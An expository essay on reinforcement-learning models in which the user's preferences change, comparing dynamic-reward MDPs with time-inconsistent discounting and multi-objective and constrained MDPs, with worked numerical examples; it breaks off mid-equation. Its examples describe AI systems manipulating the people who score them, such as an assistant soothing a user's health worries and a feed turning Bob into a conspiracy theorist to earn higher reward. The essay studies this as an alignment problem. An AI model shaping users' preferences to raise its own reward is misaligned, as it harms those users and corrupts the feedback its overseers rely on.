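# Reward as a changeable state: how it differs from non-stationary, multi-objective and time-inconsistent decision processes

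## Decision processes and an example of a user whose wishes change

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error. A reward function gives a number to each step the system takes, and the system aims for a high total. Most of the theory assumes that the reward function stays fixed. This assumption suits chess, where a win is worth the same whenever it comes, but it suits people less well. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman, Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, for the sake of her health. Later she asks it to disregard that instruction and order her fast food. The assistant now has two conflicting instructions, and a reward function based on the first will give lower scores to actions that satisfy the second.

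Alice may have changed her mind for reasons of her own. In another version of the story, the assistant influenced her. During training it learned that soothing her worries about her health led to more satisfaction than urging her to eat well, so it soothed them. The assistant's actions can therefore change the standard used to judge them. Models that treat reward as a changeable state represent this by making whatever determines how Alice scores a step part of the state of the world, like the contents of her fridge. Economists and computer scientists already had models of goals that conflict with each other, drift, or undermine earlier plans. It is easiest to judge how much the newer models add by describing them all in a common vocabulary, most of which comes from the Markov decision process.

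### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of step-by-step decision-making that grew out of operations research in the 1950s. It consists of a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each possible next state, given the current state and action) and a reward for each step. At each step, the agent (whatever makes the choices) observes the state, picks an action, receives the reward and moves to a new state. Everything outside the agent is its environment.

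Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* uses the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one or, when the charge is low, recharge. Each can gives a reward of 1. If the battery runs out during a search, someone has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3. Searching brings in more cans than waiting but drains the battery, so the robot has to weigh the immediate reward against the charge it will have left.

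A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state, or with what probability it does each thing. A trajectory is the full record of one run: state, action, next state, next action and so on. The horizon, H, is the number of steps over which reward adds up. The usual aim is then to find the policy π with the largest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

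Here R is the reward function, s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, and the symbol in front of the bracket denotes the average over all trajectories π can produce, weighted by their probability. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher average. With a finite horizon, the best action can depend on how many steps remain. Recharging gives the robot no reward in itself, so on the last step it is never better than waiting, but with fifty steps left it may well be the best action.

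Some tasks have no natural last step, so the plain sum of rewards can grow without limit. The standard remedy is exponential discounting, which multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent myopic.

Exponential discounting also shrinks a reward by the same proportion for each step of delay, wherever the delay falls. Later models give up this property. Suppose the agent can have 10 now or 12 one step later, with γ = 0.9. The later reward is worth 10.8 now (own arithmetic), so waiting is better. If both rewards are moved fifty steps into the future, their values shrink by the same factor and waiting is still better. An agent that discounts this way therefore does not drop a plan merely because the time to carry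 it out has come.

### What belongs in the state

In a Markov model, the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this condition as a restriction on the state rather than on the world, since the state has to contain every fact about the past that affects the future. If the condition fails, a modeller can therefore restore it by enlarging the state. For example, if the can-collecting robot finds nothing in rooms it has just cleared, its battery level is no longer enough to predict the outcome of a search, but its battery level and a list of recently visited rooms are. Including the entire history of the run in the state always works, but the number of possible states grows quickly. With two possible actions at each step, there are already 1,024 different histories after ten steps (own arithmetic).

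The same repair can be used for facts about a person. If what somebody enjoys today depends on what they watched yesterday, the modeller adds their present taste to the state. This component is the reward parameter, θ, which stands for whatever about the person determines how they score a step now. Carroll and colleagues call it the cognitive state and define it broadly enough to include beliefs and emotions as well as preferences.

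A component of a state is endogenous if the agent's actions can affect it and exogenous if it evolves regardless of them. In the inventory example of *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026), the stock on hand is endogenous because the agent decides how much to order, while customer demand is exogenous.

Computer scientists mostly care about this distinction because it makes learning and planning easier. In *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026) prove bounds on regret, the reward an agent misses out on while it is still learning. The leading terms of those bounds depend on the size of only the exogenous part of the state space. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves a related result for rewards that are the sum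 of two parts, one of which depends only on exogenous components. A planner can ignore that part, because any policy that is best for the remainder is best for the whole. For example, if sunshine puts a user in a good mood and raises every score by the same amount, the increase doesn't affect what an assistant should do.

Wishes that change by themselves are a harder case. They are exogenous, but a planner cannot ignore them because they determine which action pleases the person. Some definitions of exogenous exclude them. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022), for example, exogenous components have no influence on the reward. If θ is exogenous, an assistant has to follow the user's taste, and perhaps forecast it. Sutton and Barto observe that if actions affect only the immediate reward, an agent can maximise the total by maximising each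 reward separately. This applies to an assistant whose user changes for outside reasons, provided that nothing else in the state depends on its choices. It no longer applies once the assistant's choices also shape θ, because an action that scores badly today may raise the total by producing a user who gives higher scores tomorrow.

The textbook framework contains a partial safeguard. Sutton and Barto always place the computation of reward outside the agent, because it defines the task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". The robot therefore cannot simply give itself a higher reward. But it can change parts of its environment, such as the battery it drains and refills, and a person whose judgements supply the reward is also part of the environment. The definition of an MDP does not prevent the agent from changing that person through what it shows or tells them.

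### Bob and the conspiracy feed

In Carroll and colleagues' main example of this possibility, at each step an AI system either shows a man named Bob conspiracy content or leaves him alone. Bob is either "natural", as he is at the start, or "influenced", meaning he is a conspiracy theorist. Whatever he was before, showing him the content makes him influenced at the next step, and leaving him alone makes him natural. Nothing else changes, and there is no randomness.

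| | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's score for the step | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob's score for the step | −100 | 100 |
| Bob at the next step | natural | influenced |

Carroll and colleagues give the two scores for showing, −100 and 100, in their discussion of Bob. The scores for leaving him alone come from a parallel example in the same paper, in which an AI personal trainer can either nudge a tired woman, Diana, to exercise or do nothing. Tired Diana scores doing nothing at 10 and a nudge at −100, while energised Diana scores them at −100 and 100. Carroll and colleagues describe the two cases as mathematically indistinguishable, so Diana's scores can be used for Bob. Her scores also fit a separate claim about Bob, that if each step counts as he scores it at that moment, showing gives a higher total only when the horizon is at least three steps.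 Any score from 0 to 33 for leaving natural Bob alone would satisfy that claim (own arithmetic), so the claim supports the 10 but does not prove it.

Each row of scores covers every step of a run, including steps at which Bob is in the other condition. Natural Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracies, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob would want it always to show them, even if he stopped being one. The two Bobs give opposite scores to the same step, which is a stronger disagreement than an ordinary change of taste. Someone who likes soup in January and salad in July can agree in both months that soup suits January, so a single reward function with the season in its state describes that person completely. Each Bob is a separate evaluator, meaning the person as he judges under one value of θ.

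A run of four steps shows how this works. The system shows the content twice and then leaves Bob alone twice (own arithmetic).

| Step | Bob at this step | Action | Natural Bob's score | Influenced Bob's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | natural | show | −100 | 100 |
| 1 | influenced | show | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | influenced | leave alone | 10 | −100 |
| 3 | natural | leave alone | 10 | −100 |
| Total | | | −180 | 0 |

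The two score columns depend only on the actions, so when one Bob judges the whole run, the total doesn't depend on which Bob is present at each step. If a run of H steps shows conspiracy content at k of them, natural Bob's total is 10H − 110k and influenced Bob's is 200k − 100H. Natural Bob therefore wants the content never shown (k = 0), and influenced Bob wants it shown at every step (k = H). Over ten steps, never showing it scores 100 with natural Bob and −1,000 with influenced Bob, while always showing it scores −1,000 and 1,000 (own arithmetic). With either Bob as the only judge, the problem is an ordinary MDP with an obvious answer, but no policy is best for both. Carroll and colleagues call this normative ambiguity.

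The example is crude, since nobody becomes a conspiracy theorist in one step and recovers in the next. The scores don't come from an experiment either. Carroll and colleagues chose them as plausible answers from a person asked, in each condition, to rate every possible step. They argue that if Bob strongly disliked conspiracy theorists, he might well give such content low ratings even for a future in which he had become one. Their examples are meant to prove that certain failures can happen, and they make no claim about how often.

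The policy each Bob would want for ever does not depend on the exact scores. Multiplying or dividing all of influenced Bob's scores by ten does not change which policy he prefers. The exact scores matter when natural Bob's are added to influenced Bob's, because the sum assumes that a point means the same to both. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons between a person's earlier and later selves make sense.

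### Four questions for every model

Bob's case differs from the can-collecting robot's in four ways, and each difference raises a question about any model of changing, multiple or inconsistent goals.

1. Does the reward function vary? The robot's rewards differ from step to step, since a can is worth 1 and a rescue −3, but the rule behind them never changes. Bob's own rating of the same content goes from −100 to 100 within a step.

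2. Can the agent's actions move it? A user whose interests shift with age or the seasons has a varying reward function that an assistant can only track. The system that chooses Bob's feed decides which Bob will be there at the next step.

3. How many evaluators can score one step? In the textbook MDP the reward for a step is a single number. In Bob's case there are two numbers for every step, and both remain available whichever Bob is present, a feature that Carroll and colleagues build into their formal model, the dynamic-reward MDP.

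4. Who chooses the objective? An objective, written U, is a rule that turns a whole trajectory into one score by settling which evaluator counts for which step. For the robot, the designer picks the rewards, adds them up and leaves little to argue about. For Bob, someone must decide whether natural Bob, influenced Bob or some mixture of the two has the say, and the best policy depends on that decision. If natural Bob judges alone, it is never to show the content; if influenced Bob does, it is always to show it. A weighted average of their scores leads to one or the other of these, depending on the weights (own arithmetic). *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on the dynamic-reward MDP, contains the same point in general form: once a model includes preference change, alignment stays underdetermined until someone makes an assumption about which preferences should count. The payoff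 table cannot supply that assumption. Diana's table is identical to Bob's, and a person who thinks the trainer right to nudge her off the couch may still want the system to leave Bob alone.

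## Plans that later selves reject: time-inconsistent models since 1955

Bob disagrees with his earlier self because the feed has changed what he likes. People can also abandon their own plans while their tastes stay the same, and economists studied this simpler case first. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) imagined a person who has a fixed stock to consume over some period, makes the best plan for using it, and may revise the plan at any later date. He concluded that the person would generally not keep to the plan, even if everything, including their own desires, turned out as forecast.

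In his model, a person standing at date τ scores a consumption plan C by

$$\Phi_\tau=\int_0^T \lambda(t-\tau)\,u[C(t),t]\,dt$$

Here u is the pleasure that consumption brings at date t, and λ is the discount function, a weight that depends only on the time between t and the present date τ. Strotz's example is champagne on his birthday. The birthday makes the champagne more enjoyable, and this effect is part of u because it depends on the calendar date. Impatience is part of λ, so the weight on the champagne usually rises as the birthday approaches.

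As time passes, u stays the same, but λ applies to delays counted from the new date. In 1956, a person dividing consumption between 1957 and 1958 compares the weight for a one-year delay with the weight for a two-year delay. In 1957, the same person compares the weight for no delay with the weight for a one-year delay. The 1956 plan is still the best one only if the ratio between the two weights is the same in both years. Only exponential discounting, λ(t) = k^t, keeps this ratio the same at every date, and Strotz called it the "harmony case".

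The result requires λ to depend only on distance. Tyson (2007) drops that restriction in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner* and shows that plans stay consistent if and only if the weight that a planner at date t puts on date s can be written as σ(s)/σ(t), for some function σ of the calendar. Suppose σ is 1 on Monday, 0.9 on Tuesday and 0.3 on Wednesday. The daily discount is far from constant, but Wednesday counts a third as much as Tuesday whether the planner decides on Monday or on Tuesday (own arithmetic), so the planner has no reason to replan. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contains a matching result for decision processes, which is that an optimal policy without randomness exists even if the discount factor changes with the date and the transition. Varying discounts therefore don't make plans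 inconsistent unless the weight on a date, relative to other dates, changes merely because the date has come closer.

### Present bias and three ways to plan

Behavioural economists have found substantial evidence that people do not discount exponentially. One common alternative is hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward at delay d the weight 1/(1 + d). Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, illustrate it with a person who prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 after 31 days to $100 after 30. On day 30, this person switches and takes the $100.

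A simpler form is quasi-hyperbolic or beta-delta discounting, which *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits to the economist David Laibson. Today's reward has weight 1, tomorrow's βδ, the next day's βδ² and so on. Here δ is the ordinary exponential discount factor, and β, when it is below 1, reduces the weight of all later rewards by the same proportion.

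With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, a reward on any future day counts half as much as the same reward today. Suppose a person can have 10 on one day or 15 the day after. While both days are in the future, the options are worth 5 and 7.5, so the person prefers to wait. On the day of the smaller reward, the options are worth 10 and 7.5, so the person prefers the 10 (own arithmetic). The preference changes even though the person has learned nothing new and likes money as much as before.

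Strotz described three ways people deal with time inconsistency. Naive planners, as economists call them, do not notice it and keep making plans and breaking them. Committed planners notice it and find a way to bind their later selves. Sophisticated planners also notice it, and choose the best plan among those they will actually carry out. Tyson traces the terms "naive" and "sophisticated" to a 1968 article by Robert Pollak.

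Suppose the 10 becomes available on day 1 and the 15 on day 2, and on day 0 a bank offers a locked deposit that pays only 13 on day 2. The three planners then behave differently (own arithmetic).

| Planner | Choice on day 0 | What follows | Received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed (can bind the later self free of charge) | Binds the day-1 self to wait | No choice left on day 1 | 15 on day 2 |
| Sophisticated | Compares 6.5 for the deposit with 5 for the 10 that the day-1 self would take, and buys the deposit | No choice left on day 1 | 13 on day 2 |
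| Naive | Compares 6.5 for the deposit with 7.5 for waiting, and refuses the deposit | Takes the money on day 1 | 10 on day 1 |

The sophisticated planner knowingly gives up 2 to control a later self, who will resent it because on day 1 the 13 is worth only 6.5, less than the 10 they might have had. Strotz expected such regret, because without it there would be no reason to precommit. His examples include Christmas savings clubs with poor returns, joining the army, and his choice to have his university salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. Alice's request that her assistant refuse any later order for unhealthy food is the same kind of precommitment. Strotz also explained why people do not bind themselves more often: they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and will give something up to keep their options open.

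Researchers disagree about which planner best describes real people. In 1997, Laibson took large holdings of illiquid assets such as pensions and houses as a sign that investors want to restrict their later selves, though he conceded that people have other reasons to buy a house. Tyson instead suggests that many retirement plans are better understood as incentive schemes, which paternalistic employers and governments design to steer people who would not have restricted themselves. He also thinks that economists came to assume sophistication largely by describing it as standard practice. The question matters for an AI assistant too, because a sophisticated user will ask for a way to restrict their later choices, while a naive user with the same tastes will see no need for one.

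### A game between selves

Strotz's method for finding a sophisticated person's plan was wrong. He let the present self rearrange consumption only within a very short interval, with all later consumption held fixed. This led him to replace the true discount function with the exponential curve that has the same slope at the present moment, and then maximise as usual. According to Encarnacion, in *A Simple Solution to the Strotz Consistency Problem*, Pollak judged the method faulty in 1968 and proposed another, and Strotz apparently accepted the criticism. The method ignores how later selves react. Someone who spends more today leaves a smaller stock to later selves, who will make different choices from the ones the plan assumed.

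Later economists included those reactions by treating the person at each date as a separate player in a game. Peleg and Yaari did so in 1973. A solution is then an equilibrium, a policy from which no self would want to depart as long as all the later selves follow it. Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes*, state the condition for any discount function. For beta-delta weights it reduces to the following (own derivation). A policy π is an equilibrium if, in every state s, the action π(s) maximises

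$$r(s,a)+\beta\delta\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

over all actions a, where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and V is the value of following π from then on, discounted by δ alone:

$$V(s)=r(s,\pi(s))+\delta\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

The factor β appears in the choice but not in V because today's self multiplies all future rewards by the same β. It can be taken outside the sum, which leaves exponential discounting inside. But tomorrow's self will not choose by V. It will apply β to everything after tomorrow, so it will often pick a different action from the one today's self would pick for it. In an ordinary MDP the two actions are the same, and a single value function is used both to make the choice and to evaluate its result.

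The deposit example illustrates the condition (own arithmetic). On day 1, taking the money scores 10 and waiting scores 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, so the day-1 self takes it and V on day 1 is 10. On day 0, leaving the money accessible therefore scores 0.5 × 10 = 5, compared with 0.5 × 13 = 6.5 for the deposit. The naive planner wrongly uses 15 instead of 10 for V.

When a problem has a last step, this kind of backward calculation always produces an equilibrium. Without a last step, there may be no equilibrium or more than one, and a household chore can illustrate both cases. Suppose doing the chore gives a reward of −10 that day and 30 the next day, with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. The figures that follow are my own calculations.

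- Doing the chore today scores −10 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 30 = 3.5.
- If tomorrow's self is certain to do it, waiting scores 0.5 × 0.9 × (−10 + 27) = 7.65, so today's self waits.
- If no later self will ever do it, waiting scores 0, so today's self does it.

"Always do it" is therefore not an equilibrium, since each self would leave the chore to the next one. "Never do it" is not one either, since each self would rather do the chore than see it left undone. These are the only deterministic rules that depend only on whether the chore is done. A randomised rule in which each self does the chore with a probability of about 8% is an equilibrium, because waiting and acting then both score 3.5 and no self gains by departing from the rule. On average the chore waits about twelve days under this rule, although every self would rather do it now than wait that long.

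There are more solutions if the rule can also depend on the date. Suppose everyone expects the chore to be done on day 0 or, failing that, on day 9, day 18 and so on. If a self whose turn it is skips the chore, the wait is nine days and worth 3.3, so they do it. On any other day the wait is eight days or less and worth at least 3.66, so they wait. The cycle can start on any of nine days, so there are nine equilibria, with delays from zero to eight days. The day-0 self prefers the one in which tomorrow's self does the chore, but cannot make everyone expect it.

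The chore is a small case of a general finding. Bayraktar and colleagues give a two-state example, with a discount function that averages two exponentials, in which none of the four deterministic policies is an equilibrium. They prove that a randomised equilibrium exists for general discount functions when there are finitely many states, under technical conditions on how smoothly rewards and transitions vary with the action. Under exponential discounting, randomisation adds nothing, because a deterministic policy can always reach the same value.

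According to Bayraktar and colleagues, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak showed that under beta-delta discounting an equilibrium exists in which the person randomises between at most two actions in any state. Their proof rewrites beta-delta discounting in terms of an exponential problem, so it doesn't carry over to other discount functions.

The problem of multiple solutions has proved harder to resolve. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, Krusell and Smith put beta-delta consumers into the standard model of economic growth and found a continuum of equilibria. Asheim (1997), in *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*, argued that the equilibrium concept is too weak and needs a refinement to pick out a sensible solution. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use equilibrium to define what a person wants, because two assistants could each implement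 an equilibrium for the same user and behave differently.

### Teaching a machine to plan for several selves

Computer scientists who wrote learning algorithms for hyperbolic discounting mostly did not treat the problem as a game between successive selves. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, observe that this work aims at precommitment policies, which are best as judged by the initial self. Bayraktar and colleagues say more bluntly that those who designed such algorithms failed to notice that the resulting policies cannot be sustained. The criticism is strongest when the learner models a person, who will reconsider. A machine may well be able to keep to the plan it was given on day 0, but then somebody has to justify putting the first self's preferences ahead of those of later selves.

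Learning an equilibrium is harder because updating a policy no longer reliably improves it. Policy iteration, a standard method, evaluates the current policy, changes the action in each state to the best reply, and repeats. In an ordinary MDP, each round gives a policy at least as good as the last one from every state. Under time inconsistency, a change that is better by Tuesday's preferences may be worse by Monday's. *A non-zero-sum game with reinforcement learning under mean-variance framework* (2025) studies investors who value a high average return and dislike variance, which also makes preferences inconsistent. It warns that updates no longer guarantee improvement and that its algorithm depends more than usual on the choice of parameters.

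In the chore example, policy iteration never settles on a policy. If it starts from "never do it", the best reply is to do the chore, so the next policy is "always do it". The best reply to that policy is to wait, which brings back "never do it", and the algorithm alternates between the two for ever (own arithmetic).

Cao and Wang found conditions under which policy iteration avoids such cycles. They add entropy regularisation, a small bonus for policies that spread their probability over several actions, so that each update produces a smooth mixture instead of jumping to a single action. If discounting is strong enough, the policies converge exponentially fast to a unique equilibrium of the modified problem. This is plausible, since a self who cares little about the future will hardly react to what later selves do. Convergence is not guaranteed under weak discounting. In one of their two-state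 examples, policy iteration settles into a cycle of length two even though the modified problem has a single equilibrium.

They also bound how far the computed policy is from an equilibrium of the original problem. Part of the error comes from the bonus and shrinks as the bonus gets smaller. The rest comes from stopping after finitely many rounds, and it shrinks more slowly from round to round when the bonus is smaller, so choosing the bonus means balancing the two errors.

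### Inferring fixed tastes from inconsistent choices

An assistant usually has to infer what the user wants before it can plan, and much of its evidence is what the user does. The standard approach assumes that people choose the best option apart from random error. Evans and colleagues point out that this approach goes wrong with a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. The algorithm may predict the smoking very well and conclude that the person values it.

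They replaced the assumption with a model of an agent who discounts hyperbolically. At a delay of d steps from the moment of planning, the agent's expected utility for an action a in state s is

$$\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a]=\frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

where U is the agent's undiscounted utility, k sets the strength of the discounting and a′ is the action the agent expects to take next. The two types of agent differ only in how they predict a′. The naive agent predicts it with the delay d + 1, as if a later self would look at the options from today's distance. The sophisticated agent predicts it with a delay of zero, which is the delay the later self will really use. When either agent acts, d is zero.

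The algorithm then considers many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discount strength, agent type and random error, and uses this model with Bayes' rule to find which ones make the observed choices likely.

The test case is a simulated neighbourhood with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. One agent takes the shortest path towards the café but goes into a donut store it passes. The algorithm infers that the agent either makes a lot of random errors or is naive. If it is naive, it must prefer the café to the donuts, since it set out for the café, but not strongly enough to resist the donuts. Another agent takes a longer route that avoids the donut store, which fits a sophisticated planner.

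In another test, the agent ended up at the donut store in two of three episodes. The algorithm still gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A version that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the café visit as noise.

Evans and colleagues compared these conclusions with the judgments of 50 people who saw the same three episodes. Of these, 54% inferred a preference for the café. The margin of error was plus or minus 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. It does count against the rule that people value most what they choose most often, since under that rule nearly everyone should have said donuts. Agreement with human judges is also an indirect test, because nobody knows a simulated diner's true preferences, and the researchers list better standards of evaluation as future work.

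The method recovers U, the utilities before discounting. This favors one self over another, because it treats the pull of the nearby donut as a bias and the undiscounted ranking as the person's real preference. Many people would agree about donuts, but Strotz doubted that there was a neutral way to choose between the selves. He compared the person over time to "an infinity of individuals" and concluded that consumer sovereignty, the idea that people's own choices should decide, has no meaning when those choices conflict across time. In practice, he suggested trusting people's allocations for periods that begin a couple of years ahead, because immediate temptation doesn't affect those choices.

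### Bob with a discount function

Time inconsistency can produce a Bob who changes his mind about conspiracy videos. Suppose a video gives him 60 on the day he watches it and −100 the next day, from lost sleep and quarrels, and that β = 0.5 and δ = 1. A video tomorrow is worth 30 − 50 = −20 to him, so he asks the system to block it. When tomorrow comes, the same video is worth 60 − 50 = 10, and he wants to watch it (own arithmetic). Every day he would block the next day's video and watch today's. Being sophisticated doesn't help him unless he can bind himself, since watching today doesn't affect what he can watch later. Without a lock, the equilibrium is to watch every day, even though each video leaves him 40 worse off in undiscounted terms.

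This Bob could use an assistant that honours yesterday's request to block videos. He differs in two ways from the Bob of Carroll and colleagues. He always wants today's video, whereas their natural Bob gives it −100. He never wants future videos, whereas their influenced Bob wants the content at every later step. Asking Bob about next month's videos would therefore help to tell the cases apart. If he wants them blocked next month but shown today, the delay may explain the reversal. If he wants them next month too, beta-delta discounting cannot explain it, and something else about him has changed.

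A choice that looks like a change in taste may have another explanation, such as a false belief. In one of their experiments, Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the donut and café episodes without telling them what the agents knew or had chosen before. False beliefs and plain preferences rated higher than time inconsistency, both in people's explanations and in the algorithm's results. One person thought that the diner hadn't known about a nearer donut store, and another that he had set out for the noodle shop and found it closed. Temptation got the highest ratings only when the judges knew that the agent was well informed and had favoured the café before. Without that information it rated lower, partly because it explains the choice only for a narrow range of utilities, whereas a false belief does so for many. In their 2002 review of research on discounting, Frederick, Loewenstein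 and O'Donoghue likewise stressed that time preference must be distinguished from the many other considerations that affect choices over time.

In the discounting model, an AI system also cannot influence which self will judge it. Thursday's self judges on Thursday, whatever the system showed on Wednesday. The system can change what Bob has watched and which options remain open to him, and it can enforce or ignore a lock. It cannot change β or make Thursday's Bob judge Thursday's video as if it were still a month away. This distinguishes the model from those in which past consumption alters taste, and from the payoff table in which a single video replaces one Bob with another.

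The equilibrium idea applies beyond discounting. In the framework of Cao and Wang, the reward may depend on the person's state when evaluating, as well as on the date, and actions can change that state. The definition allows the state to include Bob's condition, natural or influenced. If each Bob scores all the remaining steps with his own row of the payoff table, the only equilibrium over any finite horizon is to leave Bob alone while he is natural and show him the content while he is influenced (own arithmetic). With H steps left, natural Bob gets 10H by following this policy and −100H by departing from it once, because a single video would make him influenced and the videos would continue. Influenced Bob gets 100H by following it and −100H by departing.

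A system that followed this policy would never turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but if he already was one, it would never let him stop. It would treat him the same whether he had found the videos himself or an earlier version of the system had shown them to him.

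## Several goals at once: multi-objective and constrained models

The equilibrium for the two Bobs gives each control over the steps at which he is present. A designer might prefer to give both a say over every step, and so treat pleasing natural Bob and pleasing influenced Bob as two goals to pursue at once. Models with several goals have existed since about 1980, because engineers often face conflicting goals, such as making public transport both fast and clean.

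### Vector rewards and the Pareto front

A multi-objective MDP has the same states, actions and transitions as an ordinary MDP, but its reward function returns a vector, a list with one number for each goal. A policy's value is then also a vector, containing the average total reward for each goal. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) explains that these values give only a partial order over policies. If one policy is faster and another cleaner, neither is better until someone decides how much each quality matters.

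Some policies can be compared without such a judgement. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it scores at least as high on every goal and higher on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. With three steps and two Bobs, a system that doesn't randomise can reach four pairs of totals (own arithmetic).

| Steps at which the system shows the content | Natural Bob's total | Influenced Bob's total |
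|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | −300 |
| 1 | −80 | −100 |
| 2 | −190 | 100 |
| 3 | −300 | 300 |

All four are on the Pareto front, because each extra showing lowers natural Bob's total by 110 and raises influenced Bob's by 200. This is what Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity, described in older terms. If one policy were best for every evaluator, it would dominate or equal all the others, and the front would contain only one pair of totals (own derivation). The idea that several evaluators can score the same step is therefore much older than the dynamic-reward MDP.

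### Turning several totals into one

Choosing a point on the front requires a scalarisation function, which turns the vector into a single number. The most common kind, linear scalarisation, multiplies each total by a positive weight and adds the results. The weights sum to 1.

Let w be natural Bob's weight and 1 − w influenced Bob's. Leaving Bob alone for one step scores 10w − 100(1 − w) = 110w − 100, and showing him the content scores −100w + 100(1 − w) = 100 − 200w. Showing him the content scores higher when w is below 20/31, or about 0.645 (own arithmetic). The horizon multiplies both scores equally, so the threshold doesn't depend on the number of steps.

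Equal weights therefore lead the system to show the content at every step. Over three steps, showing it scores 0 and leaving Bob alone scores −135, because the choice changes influenced Bob's score by 200 points a step and natural Bob's by 110. If the designer divides influenced Bob's scores by ten, the threshold falls to about 0.154 and equal weights favour leaving Bob alone (own arithmetic).

Linear weights are convenient because a planner can apply them to each step's reward before adding up. The result is an ordinary MDP, which always has an optimal policy that needs neither randomness nor memory. Roijers and colleagues describe three situations in which it still makes sense to keep the goals separate:

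- The weights are unknown when planning happens. For example, the price of pollution credits may change daily, and a transport planner cannot compute a new plan every day.
- The users cannot state their weights. Few people can put a number on a view that a new railway would spoil, but many can choose between finished plans.
- The scalarisation function is not linear, and the problem no longer reduces to an easy MDP.

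In the first two situations, the planner computes a coverage set, which contains at least one best policy for every choice of weights. With linear weights, Bob's coverage set needs only two policies, "never show" and "always show". At w = 20/31, all four rows tie.

People sometimes scalarise without noticing. When an annotator picks the better of two chatbot answers, that single choice combines their views on truthfulness, safety, privacy and other goals. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proposes also recording annotators' reasons, so that the system can work out which of them should matter in a given context. It warns that treating all disagreement as noise leads to averaging, even though people may disagree because they care about different goals.

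### When a fixed rule for each state is not enough

Roijers and colleagues give an example of a preference that linear weights cannot represent. A mining company can work at a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. The owner prefers the mixed site because it partly satisfies two clients. If the mixed site yields too little, it is not optimal under any set of linear weights, so only a non-linear function can represent the owner's preference.

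Under a non-linear function, doing the same thing every time may no longer be best. An example that Roijers and colleagues adapt from a 1982 paper by White has one state and three actions, with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the third action gives (10, 10). Alternating between the other two gives about (15.8, 14.2), which is better for both goals (own arithmetic). This holds whenever the discount factor is above 0.5.

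The agent can achieve the same thing by tossing a coin at the start to choose between the two actions and then always taking the chosen one, which gives an average of (15, 15). Roijers and colleagues show that once such mixtures are allowed, a planner needs only the policies that are best for some linear weights, because mixing them produces every other worthwhile trade-off. They add that a coin toss may be unacceptable in some settings, such as choosing a patient's treatment.

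Bob's case also shows that averages can hide how individual runs turn out. Suppose the designer wants to make the smaller of the two totals as large as possible. Without randomness, the best choice is to show the content once in three steps, for a smaller total of −100. If the system adds a second showing with a probability of about 6%, both average totals become −87 (own arithmetic). But in any actual run Bob gets either (−80, −100) or (−190, 100), and the average of the smaller totals is about −106, worse than without randomising. Randomising helps only if the function is applied to the averages, which is how Roijers and colleagues define it. That definition suits an operator with many users better than a person who lives through one run.

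The best action can also depend on the past. In another of their examples, the agent again aims to maximise the smaller total and must choose between rewards of (4, 4) and (0, 5). If it has already collected (3, 3), it should take (4, 4) and finish with (7, 7). If it has collected (5, 0), it should take (0, 5) and finish with (5, 5), since taking (4, 4) would leave it with (9, 4). The state therefore has to include the totals so far. The agent's actions change how urgent each goal is, because a neglected goal matters more, but the rule that determines this urgency stays the same.

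### Limits instead of weights

A constrained MDP replaces the weights with limits. The agent maximises one reward while keeping the totals of the others above or below set levels. Any policy that breaks a limit ranks below every policy that keeps them all. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2023) list queue stability, safe exploration and average power use in wireless sensor networks as typical constraints.

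They credit the standard solution to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Instead of searching over policies, it searches over visit frequencies. Let x(s, a) be the average discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. If r is the main reward, c the limited one and b its minimum total, the problem is

$$\max_{x\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c(s,a)\ \ge\ b$$

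together with a balance condition for every state s′:

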